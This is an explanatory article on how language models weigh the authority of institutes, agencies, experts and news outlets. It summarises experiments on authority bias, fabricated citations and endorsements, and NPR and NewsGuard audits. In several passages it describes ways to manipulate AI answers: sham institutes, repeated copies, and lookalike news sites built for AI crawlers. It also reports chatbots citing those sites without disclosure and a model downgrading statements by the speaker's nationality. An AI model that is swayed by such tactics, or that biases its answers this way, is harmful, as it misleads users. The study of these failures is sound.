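# How language models should judge the authority of official-sounding organizations and initiatives

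## What makes an organization an authority, and why its name says little

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to produce more of it. Chatbots built on these models now answer questions that people used to take to a search engine or a professional, and many of the answers rest on something an organization published, such as a ministry's exposure limit, a medical society's guideline or a think tank's estimate. Some of these organizations are public authorities, some are sound but little known, some serve a sponsor they do not disclose, and some do not exist. Their names use the same small set of words. All of them are *official-sounding bodies*, meaning organizations or initiatives whose name or presentation suggests public, scientific or professional standing, whether or not they have any.

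Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether their gas stove could be making their child's asthma worse. The model searches the web and finds, near the top of the results, a forty-page report by the International Institute for Indoor Air Standards (an invented name), which concludes that there is no measurable risk. The model's training data doesn't mention the institute. The institute could be a research group at a technical university, the publishing arm of a gas industry association, two retired engineers with a website, or a page that somebody generated last month, and its name would fit any of these equally well.

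### Four questions that a name runs together

To decide what the report is worth, the model needs answers to four separate questions:

- Does the body exist as described, with the staff, partners and research it lists?
- Does it hold legal power, or power that someone with legal power has delegated to it?
- Is it competent on this particular subject?
- Whose interest does it serve?

A good answer to one of these questions does little to settle the others. Power is the easiest to misjudge, because it settles some matters completely and others not at all. If a dental regulator announces that someone is not on its register, that person is not a registered dentist, and no further evidence is needed. But if it announces that a mouthwash causes cancer, its power is irrelevant and the claim depends on the evidence.

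Membership organizations outside the state can also have the power to decide who may use a title. Under *Sensitive words and expressions that require prior approval*, the rules of the British company register, Companies House, a firm that wants "Chartered Accountant" in its name needs a letter from the accountants' professional body. The surveyors' body does not allow "Chartered Surveyor" in a company name at all.

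The main kinds of body differ on the four questions roughly as follows.

| Kind of body | Exists as described? | Power | Competence | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Yes; laws and official directories list it | Legal, within its remit | Usually good inside the remit | The public, and the government of the day |
| Intergovernmental organization | Yes; a treaty created it | Whatever the treaty grants, often only advice | Depends on the body | Member governments |
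| Professional association | Usually | Sometimes delegated, as with titles | Strong on its own profession | Its members, and their incomes |
| University institute | The university can confirm it | None over the public | Depends on the researchers | Scholarship, and whoever funds it |
| Think tank | Usually | None | Varies by author | Donors, often a political outlook |
| Trade association | Usually | Rarely any | Detailed knowledge of its industry | Member companies, openly |
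| Advocacy group | Usually | None | Anything from deep to none | A cause, openly |
| Front group | It exists, but its independence does not | None | Whatever the sponsor supplies | A sponsor it does not disclose |
| Sham body | No | None | None that anyone can confirm | Whoever built it |

A front group may want the same thing as a trade association, but it hides whose interests it represents. To fight proposed US smoking regulations in 1994 and 1995, the tobacco industry created a group called Get Government Off Our Back, a name that suggests annoyed citizens and doesn't mention tobacco.

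The categories overlap, and people disagree about where particular groups belong. Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, list the Competitive Enterprise Institute among the front groups that Exxon-Mobil funded, while the institute presents itself as an independent think tank. A group is a front if it conceals who is behind it, which it can do to varying degrees. Taking corporate money is not enough to make it one, since many university institutes do that too.

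Official status also doesn't guarantee reliability, and an organization can be reliable without it. In March 2020 the World Health Organization, which has about as much official standing on disease as a body can have, told the public as fact that COVID-19 was not airborne. It later accepted that the virus does spread through the air. Cochrane is a charity with no power over any doctor or hospital, but its reviews of medical trials are among the evidence that guideline writers trust most. Status still matters, because an agency working within its remit has data, staff and legal duties that a stranger's website lacks. The agency therefore deserves more trust at the start, but that trust should remain open to revision.

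### Words the law protects, and words it does not

In some places a word in a name does carry legal weight. The United Kingdom requires approval for certain words in the names of companies, limited liability partnerships and businesses. Companies House's *Choosing a company name* (2019) explains that this is to keep names from misleading or harming the public. "Institute" has one of the stricter tests. Companies House normally approves it only for an established organization that already works as an institute, typically one that does research at the highest level or a professional body of the highest standing. It suggests that new organizations register under another name and apply again later. An organization that wants to call itself a "Council" or "Commission" has to show that it will be what the name claims, and that it has the support of the people it means to govern, supervise or advise.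 A "Foundation" needs a pool of money or a regular income.

The regulations titled *The Company, Limited Liability Partnership and Business Names (Sensitive Words and Expressions)* (2014) list words that a business name can include only with consent. The list includes "Standards", "Society", "Trust" and "Sheffield", but not "International", "National", "Centre", "Initiative", "Research" or "Alliance". A name that implies a connection with government needs consent whichever words it uses.

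New York restricts different words. Under its Business Corporation Law, a business corporation needs the education commissioner's consent to use certain words in its name, including "institute", "academy", "library" and "history". The commissioner must refuse if the name is likely to make the public think that the company is a nonprofit educational organization. The New York State Education Department's list of these words does not include "council", "commission" or "foundation". For firms in the licensed professions, the department rejects "International" and "National" as misleading, along with "Cure" and "Healing".

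In Britain, the International Institute for Indoor Air Standards would need approval for two of the words in its name, but not for "International". As a business corporation in New York, it would need consent for "Institute". If its owners put up a website from a third country and never registered a company in either place, they would probably face no check at all. The name would be the same in each case, so a model can't infer much from the word "Institute" until it knows whether and where the organization is registered. Even then, approval reflects an official's view of the organization's standing on the day it applied, and doesn't cover anything it published afterwards.

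### What a web address proves

The rules for who can register a web address range from very strict to open to anyone. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, manages addresses ending in .gov and allows only US government organizations to have them, according to its *Eligibility for .gov domains*. It verifies every applicant's identity, uses the Census Bureau's criteria to help decide what counts as a government, and requires approval from a senior official in the organization.

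The .int ending is more restricted still. IANA, the office that keeps the internet's central registers, reserves it in its *INT Policy & Procedures* for organizations established by a treaty between national governments. The treaty itself must create the organization (a council decision is not enough), and the organization must have its own legal personality under international law. These requirements are also a decent working definition of an intergovernmental organization.

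Both endings are strong evidence that a body exists and is what it claims to be, but much weaker evidence of its competence. A school district can qualify for a .gov address, so a .gov page about vaccine side effects may come from people whose job is running schools. CISA's checks establish who runs a site, so its *Migrate to the .Gov Domain* overstates them when it tells government bodies that people who see .gov "know it's a website they can trust". The absence of either ending proves almost nothing, since the United Nations publishes at un.org.

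Anyone can register a .org address for a fee, as CISA tells its own applicants. Public Interest Registry, the nonprofit that runs .org, distinguishes open endings, which anyone can register, from closed ones, which require an application. It also runs .ngo and .ong, and its *PIR Policies* require registrants of those endings to certify that they meet its definition of a non-governmental organization. Few readers know these rules, and *Persuasive Technology*, the psychologist B. J. Fogg's book on how computers influence people, reports that many people associate .org with nonprofits. In the Stanford studies the book describes, representing a nonprofit raised a site's rated credibility by 1.2 points in 1999 and 0.7 points in 2002.

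### How people respond to names

Fogg uses the .org address as his example of *presumed credibility*, which is belief based on general assumptions. Tseng and Fogg describe three other types in *Credibility and Computing Technology* (1999): *reputed credibility*, based on what third parties report; *surface credibility*, based on simple inspection; and *experienced credibility*, based on first-hand dealings over time.

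The invented institute has presumed credibility because people assume that institutes do research. It has surface credibility because its report is forty pages long and neatly laid out. Its reputed credibility depends on what air-quality researchers have written about it, and a parent who has never heard of it has no experience to go on. Presumed and surface credibility are easy to fake. Reputed credibility is harder, because other people have to supply it or someone has to forge their endorsement.

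Tseng and Fogg also split credibility into expertise and trustworthiness, which correspond closely to the questions about competence and interest. They name two errors: the gullibility error is believing a source that is not credible, and the incredulity error is rejecting one that would have been useful. Writing about trust in computers, they noted that schools and other institutions were teaching people not to be gullible, but no outside group was working to reduce incredulity. A language model that dismisses every unfamiliar institute makes this more neglected error, which harms a small patients' charity with good data.

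Experiments on people show how much a name can affect readers' judgment of the same text. In *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, Doberstein (2017) tested civil servants in British Columbia, Canada. They read excerpts from policy studies on the minimum wage and on income splitting, a way of sharing taxable income within a couple, and rated each on a four-point scale from "very credible" to "not credible at all". Doberstein randomly switched the authors' names for half of the readers.

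He describes the results in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*. Under its own name, an excerpt from the Fraser Institute, a prolific think tank on the Canadian right, got the lowest average rating of all the minimum-wage texts. When the same excerpt carried the names of University of Toronto academics, its odds of a higher rating almost quadrupled. For a paper that was by Toronto economists, those odds fell 68 percent when readers thought it came from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank on the left. Overall, academics were rated highest, followed by think tanks and then advocacy groups. A replication in three more provinces with a larger sample, *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017), found the same pattern.

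Doberstein worried, in UBC Okanagan News' *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016), that officials were giving academics "a free pass", but the officials were not obviously wrong to discount the think tanks. An excerpt does not show which results its authors left out, and a reader who has noticed that an organization's findings always suit its politics has some reason to suspect an omission. The experiment cannot settle whether that suspicion justifies a fourfold swing. It does show that the word "Institute" did not visibly help the Fraser Institute. Policy officials in British Columbia very likely knew the organization already, so they were probably responding to its reputation rather than its name.

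Readers who have never heard of a group are closer to the position of a model facing an unfamiliar institute. *Reading the Fine Print*, an article on campaign-finance disclosure, reports that experiments with candidate advertisements tend to find unknown groups persuasive. In one experiment it cites, students and other adults watched advertisements that differed only in the closing line about who had paid. The sponsor was the candidate, the National Rifle Association, or an unknown group whose name suggested no party or cause. The unknown group's version was the most persuasive, and the group's perceived credibility explained the advantage. But the unknown group may have won only because its competition was weak and viewers had nothing against it. A candidate has an obvious stake in the race, the National Rifle Association has many committed opponents, and sponsors averaged only 0.38 on a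 credibility scale from 0 to 1 across the whole sample.

Pfau and colleagues ran an experiment using real front groups. Over four weeks, they measured the opinions of 204 students before and after each read a press release from one of three organizations. The National Wetlands Coalition opposed restrictions on developing wetlands, Citizens for Better Medicare opposed federal control of drug prices, and Keep America Beautiful opposed regulation to reduce litter. Each student had initially favored the government action that the group opposed. A week after the press release, the students read a news story that exposed the group and named one of its corporate sponsors.

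| Average rating, 1 to 7 | At the start | After the press release | After exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for government action | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |
| Credibility of the front group | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Credibility of the corporate sponsor | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |

The campaign modestly shifted students' opinions, and exposing the companies behind it more than reversed the shift. It is harder to tell how much the names contributed, because every student read the press release under the front group's name and none read the same text signed by Exxon-Mobil or Merck. The arguments alone might have persuaded them just as much. Before reading anything, students rated the companies as more credible than the groups, which casts some doubt on the idea that a civic-sounding name is worth a lot by itself. Pfau and colleagues also caution that students change their minds more easily than older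 adults and that the study made them pay unusual attention to the messages.

The researchers also had some of the students read a general warning about front groups a week before the press release. The warning came from "Citizens for Corporate Responsibility", a group the researchers had made up. It somewhat protected the students' views on the issue (5.45 against 5.13 for the unwarned) but did not change what they thought of the front group itself.

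### What a model has to go on

A language model can learn about an organization from its training text or from retrieved documents. If enough of the training text discussed the World Health Organization, the model can describe it without retrieving anything. This knowledge stops at the date when the training text ends, and it is thin for anything that few people wrote about. Some of it may also come from the organization's own publicity, and the model usually cannot tell which parts do. Retrieval means fetching documents, usually from the web, and adding them to the model's input before it answers. Developers use it partly because models that rely on training alone often make things up, as *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) notes. But the retrieved documents can be out of date, misleading or in conflict with one another.

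Schuster and colleagues apply two of the types of credibility to models. Presumed credibility comes from general assumptions about a kind of source, and reputed credibility comes from third-party reports. They invented their sources so that what models had learned about real organizations would not affect the results, which also lets them test for a preference for institutions. Such a preference becomes authority bias when a source's apparent status gives a claim more weight than the source's reliability justifies. In ordinary use, both types of credibility can play a part. Training supplies the general assumption that institutes do research and, for well-known bodies, a good deal of reputation as well. Retrieval can also supply reputation, but only if the search returns pages that other people wrote. If it returns the institute's own site, the model has little more than surface credibility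 to go on.

A new sham organization and a small genuine one can look very similar to a language model, because neither has left much trace in the training data and the easiest page to retrieve about each is the one it wrote itself. The sham may even have the better website. Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes the International Burke Institute, which appears to be at the center of a Russian influence operation and had research papers, its own index of national sovereignty and a list of experts who had never agreed to be on it. Reading more of such a site only makes the organization look more credible. A model can tell the two apart by lateral reading, which means leaving an organization's own pages to see what independent sources have published about it. For a patients' charity in its second year, that may be only an entry in the charity register and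 a paragraph in the local newspaper, but this is usually enough to establish that the charity is real.

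## What an institutional name alone does to a model's answer

A register entry and a newspaper paragraph help only if the model looks for them. When it doesn't, the name at the top of the report can affect the answer without being checked. Researchers measure this effect by keeping a text fixed and changing only its stated source.

An early study of what persuades models, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models of the time pairs of web paragraphs that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. It left out the web addresses, so the source's name could not affect the answers. The study measured how often a model's answer sided with each paragraph, before and after the paragraphs were edited. Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone did nothing or made a paragraph less convincing,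 while opening it with a sentence saying it was about the question made models side with it more often. This suggested that relevance affected the models' answers and that the marks of authority that impress people had little effect. Experiments that name the source have produced different results.

### Invented agencies, newspapers and people

Schuster and colleagues invented both the facts and the sources in their experiment. They started with 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities, and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters. This gave them 7,440 pairs of equally plausible but conflicting facts. They then made up four types of source: government agencies, such as the "Civil Registry" of a fictional place; newspapers, such as a fictional town's "Herald"; people with common American names; and social media users with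 random handles.

For each pair, the model sees two small tables about the same entity that differ in one value. It has to say which value is right, A or B. The researchers read off the probability that the model assigns to each letter, once with no sources and once with a source above each table. Their measure of source preference is the difference between the two:

*source preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)*

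Suppose, with invented numbers, that two tables give different birth dates for a fictional woman. Without sources, the model gives date A a probability of 0.55, perhaps only because it tends to favor the first table. When A comes from the civil registry and B from a social media user, the probability rises to 0.70. The source preference is the difference, which is 15 points in the registry's favor. Subtracting the first probability removes any preference the model had without the labels. The researchers repeat each test with the tables in the opposite order and average over all the pairs. The measure captures how far the labels move the probabilities. The labels can shift these a lot without changing the answer, and in this example the model would pick A in both cases.

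Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models. All 13 favored a value attributed to an institution or an individual over one marked "No source available". When both values had a source, 11 of the 13 favored government and newspapers over individuals. The combined ranking put government first, newspapers second and individuals last. Within a type, the models favored newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers, while academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

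The size of the preference depends heavily on which sources are being compared. In Gemma 3 4B, one of the smaller models, a government label gave a table a 29.6-point advantage over one with no source, but only a 3.4-point advantage over one from a social media user. Most of the benefit in that model came from having a name at all. That would help the International Institute for Indoor Air Standards, since its report carries a name and many web pages don't. None of the four source types is an institute, council or foundation, so the institute's place in the ranking is a guess. It would probably do well, because its name resembles the invented agencies' names more than anything else in the experiment.

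Without sources, the correct response to all these questions is that nobody can tell, so the researchers reran the experiment with a third option, "Can't be answered". Seven of the 13 models gave this option an average probability below 3 percent, and only one, Qwen2.5 32B, gave it more than half. For most models, adding sources barely changed that probability. Eleven of the 13 models also ranked the sources in the same order as before.

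Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor way to learn how those sources affect its answers. Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible, then compared the replies with the sources' measured effect on the models' answers. Out of 195 combinations of model and comparison, the stated preference matched the direction of the actual one but was stronger in 139, and it went in the opposite direction in 38. Wan and colleagues had found something similar in older models, whose ratings of how convincing a paragraph was had little to do with how often their answers sided with it over a competing paragraph.

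### A weaker source that repeats itself

The models' preference for government sources is easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues showed the models one table from a government agency and two identical tables that contradicted it, each from a different social media user. All 13 models favored the social media version, and the average shift was about 34 points.

Two sources against one could be a good reason to switch, so the researchers tested the number of sources and the number of copies separately. When both copies came from the same user, the shift was still 30 points, although repeating a claim adds no evidence. When two users shared a single table, the shift was only 6 points and the models still sided with the government. This suggests the models were responding mostly to repeated text. Telling them to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually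 didn't restore the original order. Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) worked much better in the one small model tested.

This is a practical problem for any model that answers from search results. If five websites copy a sham institute's press release, the search may return five matching pages and only one from the regulator.

### Endorsements from experts

In *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam tested whether an endorser's rank within a profession affects a model's answer. They added one line to multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine, saying that a person with a certain title "thinks the answer is" a particular letter. Each field had four titles, which in medicine ran from first-year student to board-certified physician. Each endorser backed the right answer in one version of a question and a wrong answer in another. The 11 models also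 answered the questions with no endorsement.

The pattern is clearest for a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion parameters. Its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was 54.3% without any endorsement.

| Endorser | Change in accuracy, right answer endorsed | Change in accuracy, wrong answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −0.127 | −0.019 |
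| Third-year medical student | −0.049 | −0.033 |
| Chief medical resident | +0.116 | −0.093 |
| Board-certified physician | +0.381 | −0.356 |

When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, the model answered only about 19 percent of questions correctly, which is worse than guessing among four options. It also became more confident, with its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the options, falling by 0.261. A system that passes only low-confidence answers to a human would miss many of these errors.

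Most of the loss comes in the last step, from resident to physician. A chief resident is a qualified doctor in specialist training and would probably do about as well as a physician on an exam question, so the model seems to respond more to the title than to any difference in knowledge. The top row shows the opposite problem, where the model did worse when a first-year student endorsed the right answer than when there was no endorsement, as if it had discounted the answer because of the student's low rank. Two of the Gemma models did the same.

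Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others, but their method can't establish this. They read the probabilities of the answer letters directly, without letting the models first write out the reasoning that is supposed to help, so how the models would answer after working through the question is unknown. One of the reasoning models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, scored 0.257 on MedQA with no endorsement, which is close to chance.

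### Fabricated citations and experts

A source can also make a model doubt a true claim. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) reports evidence of this from AuthorityBench, a benchmark built from 110,282 claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. The researchers paired true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, using each of the four combinations equally often. Each citation had an author, a publication and a year. Seven models responded to the claims with and without citations, and another model judged whether each response was factually wrong.

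| Model | Errors on true claims with a fabricated citation | Rise over no citation, in points | Errors on false claims with a fabricated citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | 22.3 | Fell |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 37.3% | 19.6 | Fell |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 15.0 | Fell |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | 10.2 | Rose |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | 3.8 | Rose |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | 3.7 | Rose |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | 3.2 | Barely changed |

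Llama, GPT and Claude made more errors on true claims and fewer on false ones when a fabricated citation supported the claim. Deferring to the citations would have had the opposite effect. The results are what one would expect if the citations made the models more suspicious of the claims, though Khurana and colleagues interpret them as a failure of reasoning under pressure from authority.

Some of that suspicion may be sensible, since half the citations came from a different field than the claim. DeepSeek V3.2 made errors on 7 percent of legal claims with a legal citation and 36 percent of those with a citation from another field. But real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, so the suspicion was not just a response to fake citations. The publication's prestige made almost no difference; an invented citation to an obscure journal had about the same effect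 as one to *Nature*.

Baxi (2025), in *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)*, asked nine models about authorities that do not exist. In each conversation, an interviewer model asks about a textbook concept such as natural selection, first for the main idea, then for an example and a specific detail. It then mentions something fictional, such as "Professor Eleanor Vance of the Zurich Institute for Theoretical Biology", and asks for a comment. Three other models score the accuracy of the model's reply to this from 0 to 1. In 18 percent of the conversations, that reply scored below 0.5.

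The models usually avoided serious factual errors, but it is hard to tell how much the professor's title or her institute affected their answers, because the test never attributes the same claim to a real professor or to nobody. A model that discusses Vance's thesis may also be going along with the question without believing that she exists, as Baxi acknowledges. Baxi's overall ranking of the models doesn't show how gullible they are either. Its formula counts one measure of accuracy against a model, and the models that handled the fabrication better tended to rank lower.

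### Names that models already know

With real organizations, the model's answer also reflects what it learned about them in training. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They showed the models screenshots of the same articles under the mastheads of eight news outlets and asked whether each was a credible, trustworthy news source. One model favored "yes" over "no" by roughly 550 to 1 under the *New York Times* masthead, and "no" over "yes" by about 100 to 1 under the *National Enquirer*'s. The order of the eight outlets was close to that of a professional rating service.

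Liao and Cao also varied the quality of the articles. One version of each named its sources and cited public records, while the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational wording. Switching from a weak brand to a strong one changed the verdict about 1.8 times as much as switching from the poor version to the good one. The models rated a badly sourced article under a strong brand as credible, but not a well-sourced one under a weak brand. Brand had a larger effect than content in five of the seven models.

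This is less alarming than it sounds, because Liao and Cao asked the models about the source, and an outlet's record should count for a lot there, probably more than one article does. Asking whether the article's claims were true would have been a harder test. Liao and Cao think most of the models' trust in brands is warranted. They also found that quoting an authority inside the article had almost no effect, and that naming an author had little effect in most models. An institute's name may therefore help it more when it publishes a report than when somebody else's article mentions it in passing.

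*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found that models take subject matter into account when choosing between sources. The researchers gave 12 models pairs of texts with the same meaning and different source labels. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96 percent of its comparisons when the papers were about health and 19 percent when they were about computer vision. Other results are harder to defend. Models gave different weight to a news outlet's age depending on whether the label gave its age or its founding date. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 percent of the time when the label was its name but 53 percent when the label was its X handle, so recognition depends partly on spelling. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit this with names that look like well-known ones.

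A model can also agree less with a statement because of its source, for reasons unrelated to reliability. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 disputed topics. The same models then gave 192,000 ratings of how far they agreed with the statements under ten attributions, including no author, "a person", people from three countries and several AI models. With no author given, average agreement was above 90 percent. When the author was "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models. It fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by about 6 points overall and 24 on international politics. Most of the models also agreed slightly less with texts attributed to another AI, according to the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*.

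In one case, DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence a score of 85 percent when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 percent when it was attributed to a person from China. Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Normally, people who depart from their expected position deserve more attention, because loyalty or self-interest can't explain what they said. If a gas industry association published evidence that gas stoves cause asthma, the source would be a reason to take it seriously. A model that marks a statement down for not fitting its source does the opposite of what it should.

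### When deference becomes bias

A model should trust a civil registry more than a stranger's post on matters such as dates of birth, because the registry exists to record them. Working out how much weight a source's reliability justifies helps distinguish reasonable deference from authority bias.

Suppose, using invented figures, that civil registries are right about birth dates 98 percent of the time and social media users 80 percent. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that one of them is right whenever they disagree. The chance that the registry is right and the user wrong is 0.98 × 0.20 = 0.196, and the chance of the reverse is 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016. The odds are about 12 to 1, so a model should assign a probability of about 92 percent to the registry's date. A model that moves only from 50 to 65 percent has deferred too little.

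All this assumes that the label is genuine, but anyone can type "Civil Registry" above a table. If 30 percent of such labels are fake and the dates under the fake ones are right only half the time, the average reliability of the label falls to 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.836. The model should then give the registry's date a probability of only about 56 percent. The weight a name deserves depends heavily on how often names like it are fake, and a model that can't look anything up has to guess that rate.

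The physicians in Mammen and colleagues' study were wrong as often as they were right, which real physicians presumably are not. For the DeepSeek model on MedQA, the physician's endorsement raised accuracy by 0.381 when it was right and lowered it by 0.356 when it was wrong. Following the endorsement therefore improves accuracy if physicians are right more than 48 percent of the time, and on medical exam questions they surely are. But anyone can claim the title, and someone who wants to mislead the model will use it to endorse wrong answers. The model's response to students is harder to justify. Accuracy fell whether the student was right or wrong, so no assumption about how much students know would make that response useful.

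A model makes a mistake if it weighs a table differently because the same user posted it twice, or weighs an outlet's age differently because the label words it differently. These inconsistencies are the safest evidence of bias in the literature because they are mistakes however reliable the sources are. A preference for government sources over individuals, by contrast, does not by itself show that a model has done anything wrong.

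Developers shouldn't train models to follow this ranking as a rule, either. Schuster and colleagues deny that any ranking of sources is right in every context. Lobbyists can capture institutions, they note, and marginalized people can be more credible than institutions on matters where those institutions reproduce the inequalities around them. They also cite a 1951 experiment in which American readers judged the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A ranking that always put newspapers above individuals would have wrongly favored *Pravda*.

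### Small models, forced choices and no search

Most of these experiments used small or medium-sized open models. The largest had 72 billion parameters in Schuster and colleagues' study and 32 billion in Mammen and colleagues'. Larger models will not necessarily be less affected, since Khan and colleagues and Liao and Cao both found stronger source preferences in larger models. Liao and Cao's larger models also ranked the outlets more as people do, so a larger model may well defer more but choose better sources to defer to.

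The experiments also force the model to choose A or B. When a parent asks about a gas stove, the model can answer that two sources disagree, or that it couldn't find out who runs the institute. Many of the sources in these experiments are people or news outlets. None of the experiments compares a sham institute with a genuine, little-known one making the same claim, a comparison that would show whether a model can tell them apart.

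*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real searches. It tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, as agents that searched the web for products, hotels and research papers and picked from the results. All 12 favored some websites over others even when the items met the same requirements. The study also examined pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other. When an agent picked only one item from such a pair, it picked the worse one 68 percent of the time in the median case if the worse item came from a favored site and the better one from a disfavored site. When the sites were reversed, it picked the worse item 2 percent of the time. Swapping the site labels on otherwise identical items also changed what the agents picked.

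A follow-up experiment suggests how such a preference can arise. Song and colleagues had three small models choose between products from pairs of invented shops, and at first the models chose each shop about equally often. The researchers then trained them on examples in which one shop had the better product 80 percent of the time. Afterwards the models applied that pattern even where it didn't help, picking that shop in 70 to 75 percent of cases when the two products were equally good.

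Missing information makes this worse. When a listing gave no price, agents sometimes justified choosing a favored shop by saying it was usually cheap. Adding the same price to both listings weakened the preference by 3 to 28 points in all five models tested this way. Shops and hotel sites are very different from research institutes, but reports can also lack information. If the forty-page report on gas stoves omits its funding source, a model may assume from the word "Institute" that the funding was independent.

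## What chatbots in use have done with sources that imitate institutions

In the experiments, researchers chose what the models read, but a chatbot in ordinary use searches the web, reads some of what it finds and writes an answer with links. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a rating company and several newsrooms checked how chatbots handled imitations that turned up in these searches. Most of the evidence concerns *lookalike news sites*, which present themselves as local news outlets but exist to promote a candidate, party or state. They exploit the reputation of local newspapers, much as a sham institute exploits that of research bodies.

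NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counted at least 1,265 partisan sites that imitate local news outlets in June 2024, according to Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024). The United States had 1,213 daily newspapers. That figure leaves out weeklies, broadcasters and online-only outlets, so the comparison doesn't show that most local news sites are fake.

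Making a site look established takes little work. One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, runs the Alaska Navigator and at least five similar sites in states with important Senate races. The Navigator's web address dates from March 20, 2026, but the site has an article dated January. News From The States reported that the source code shows the article came from FakerPress, a tool for generating dummy content. Journalists identified One Nation as the owner from disclosures in the sites' Meta ads, which a reader of the sites would not see.

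### Election answers in autumn 2026

NewsGuard's analysts audited seven chatbots and published the audit in *Politico* in September 2026. They collected 168 answers to election prompts involving twelve partisan sites, six on each side. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2 percent of the answers cited at least one of the sites, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. The counts below assume that each chatbot gave 24 answers, which fits all the percentages.

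| Chatbot | Share of answers citing a partisan site | Answers out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% | 17 |
| Copilot | 54.2% | 13 |
| Perplexity | 54.2% | 13 |
| Claude | 50.0% | 12 |
| Gemini | 41.7% | 10 |
| Meta AI | 37.5% | 9 |
| Grok | 29.2% | 7 |

The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but Claude and Copilot differ by only one answer. The 48.2 percent is not an estimate of how often an ordinary election question leads to one of these sites, because the prompts involved the sites themselves. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9 percent. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks published much more in the period, so this difference need not reflect a political bias in the chatbots.

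NewsGuard sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it gains if people worry about chatbots' sources. It also chose the prompts and the sites. Its commercial interest and these choices could affect the 48.2 percent figure quite a lot, but they less easily explain the 167 answers that don't mention partisanship. In 7.7 percent of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text, even if other links followed.

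A chatbot can reasonably cite a partisan site, which may report a candidate's position correctly, but presenting the site as an ordinary newspaper is a mistake. Distrusting certain types of names won't prevent that mistake. The Alaska Independent, one of the Alaskan lookalikes, belongs to American Independent Media. The Juneau Independent has no connection with it, and was the outlet that reported who was behind both the Alaska Independent and the Navigator. A chatbot that distrusted Alaskan sites called "Independent" would have rejected one of its best sources on the subject.

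In October, NPR, the US public radio network, tested a group of sites whose owner nobody has identified. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that when ChatGPT was asked which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, it put the Democrat Sean McCann at the top, credited him with the "most detailed published affordability plan" and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon's source code describes it as covering Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories were about McCann.

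The Beacon is one of ten sites that each promote one Democrat in a competitive House race. The ten belong to a group of 37 sites that the security firm VisionHeight identified. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that all 37 date from September 15 and that, according to registration records, all but one were registered within the same eight minutes. The Democratic committee for House races and one of the candidates denied involvement.

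Whoever built the sites had chatbots in mind. The sites explicitly allow a long list of the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages, and each site has a plain-text file listing its articles. Many articles are written as questions and answers, which probably helps, since Wan and colleagues found that models more often gave the answer a paragraph supported when it opened by saying it was about the question.

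NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search on October 22 and 23. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, and 17 of those cited a site posing as a local outlet. When asked about five city council candidates in Michigan, it cited the network's site every time. NPR asked each question only once, and a chatbot's answers can vary between tries. When NPR later repeated one query five times, ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time, but only some of the answers still said that McCann had the most detailed plan.

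Gemini never cited the network, and neither Google's first page of results nor its AI summaries showed it. Gemini may have used better judgment, or Google may have removed the sites from its search results before the test, in which case Gemini may never have had to judge them. In early October, VisionHeight had seen at least one of the sites on Google's first page, above the established election reference Ballotpedia, and Google told NPR that it had detected a policy violation and taken "swift action". Gemini also declined to answer seven of the questions, and it had cited partisan sites in 10 of its 24 answers in NewsGuard's audit a month earlier.

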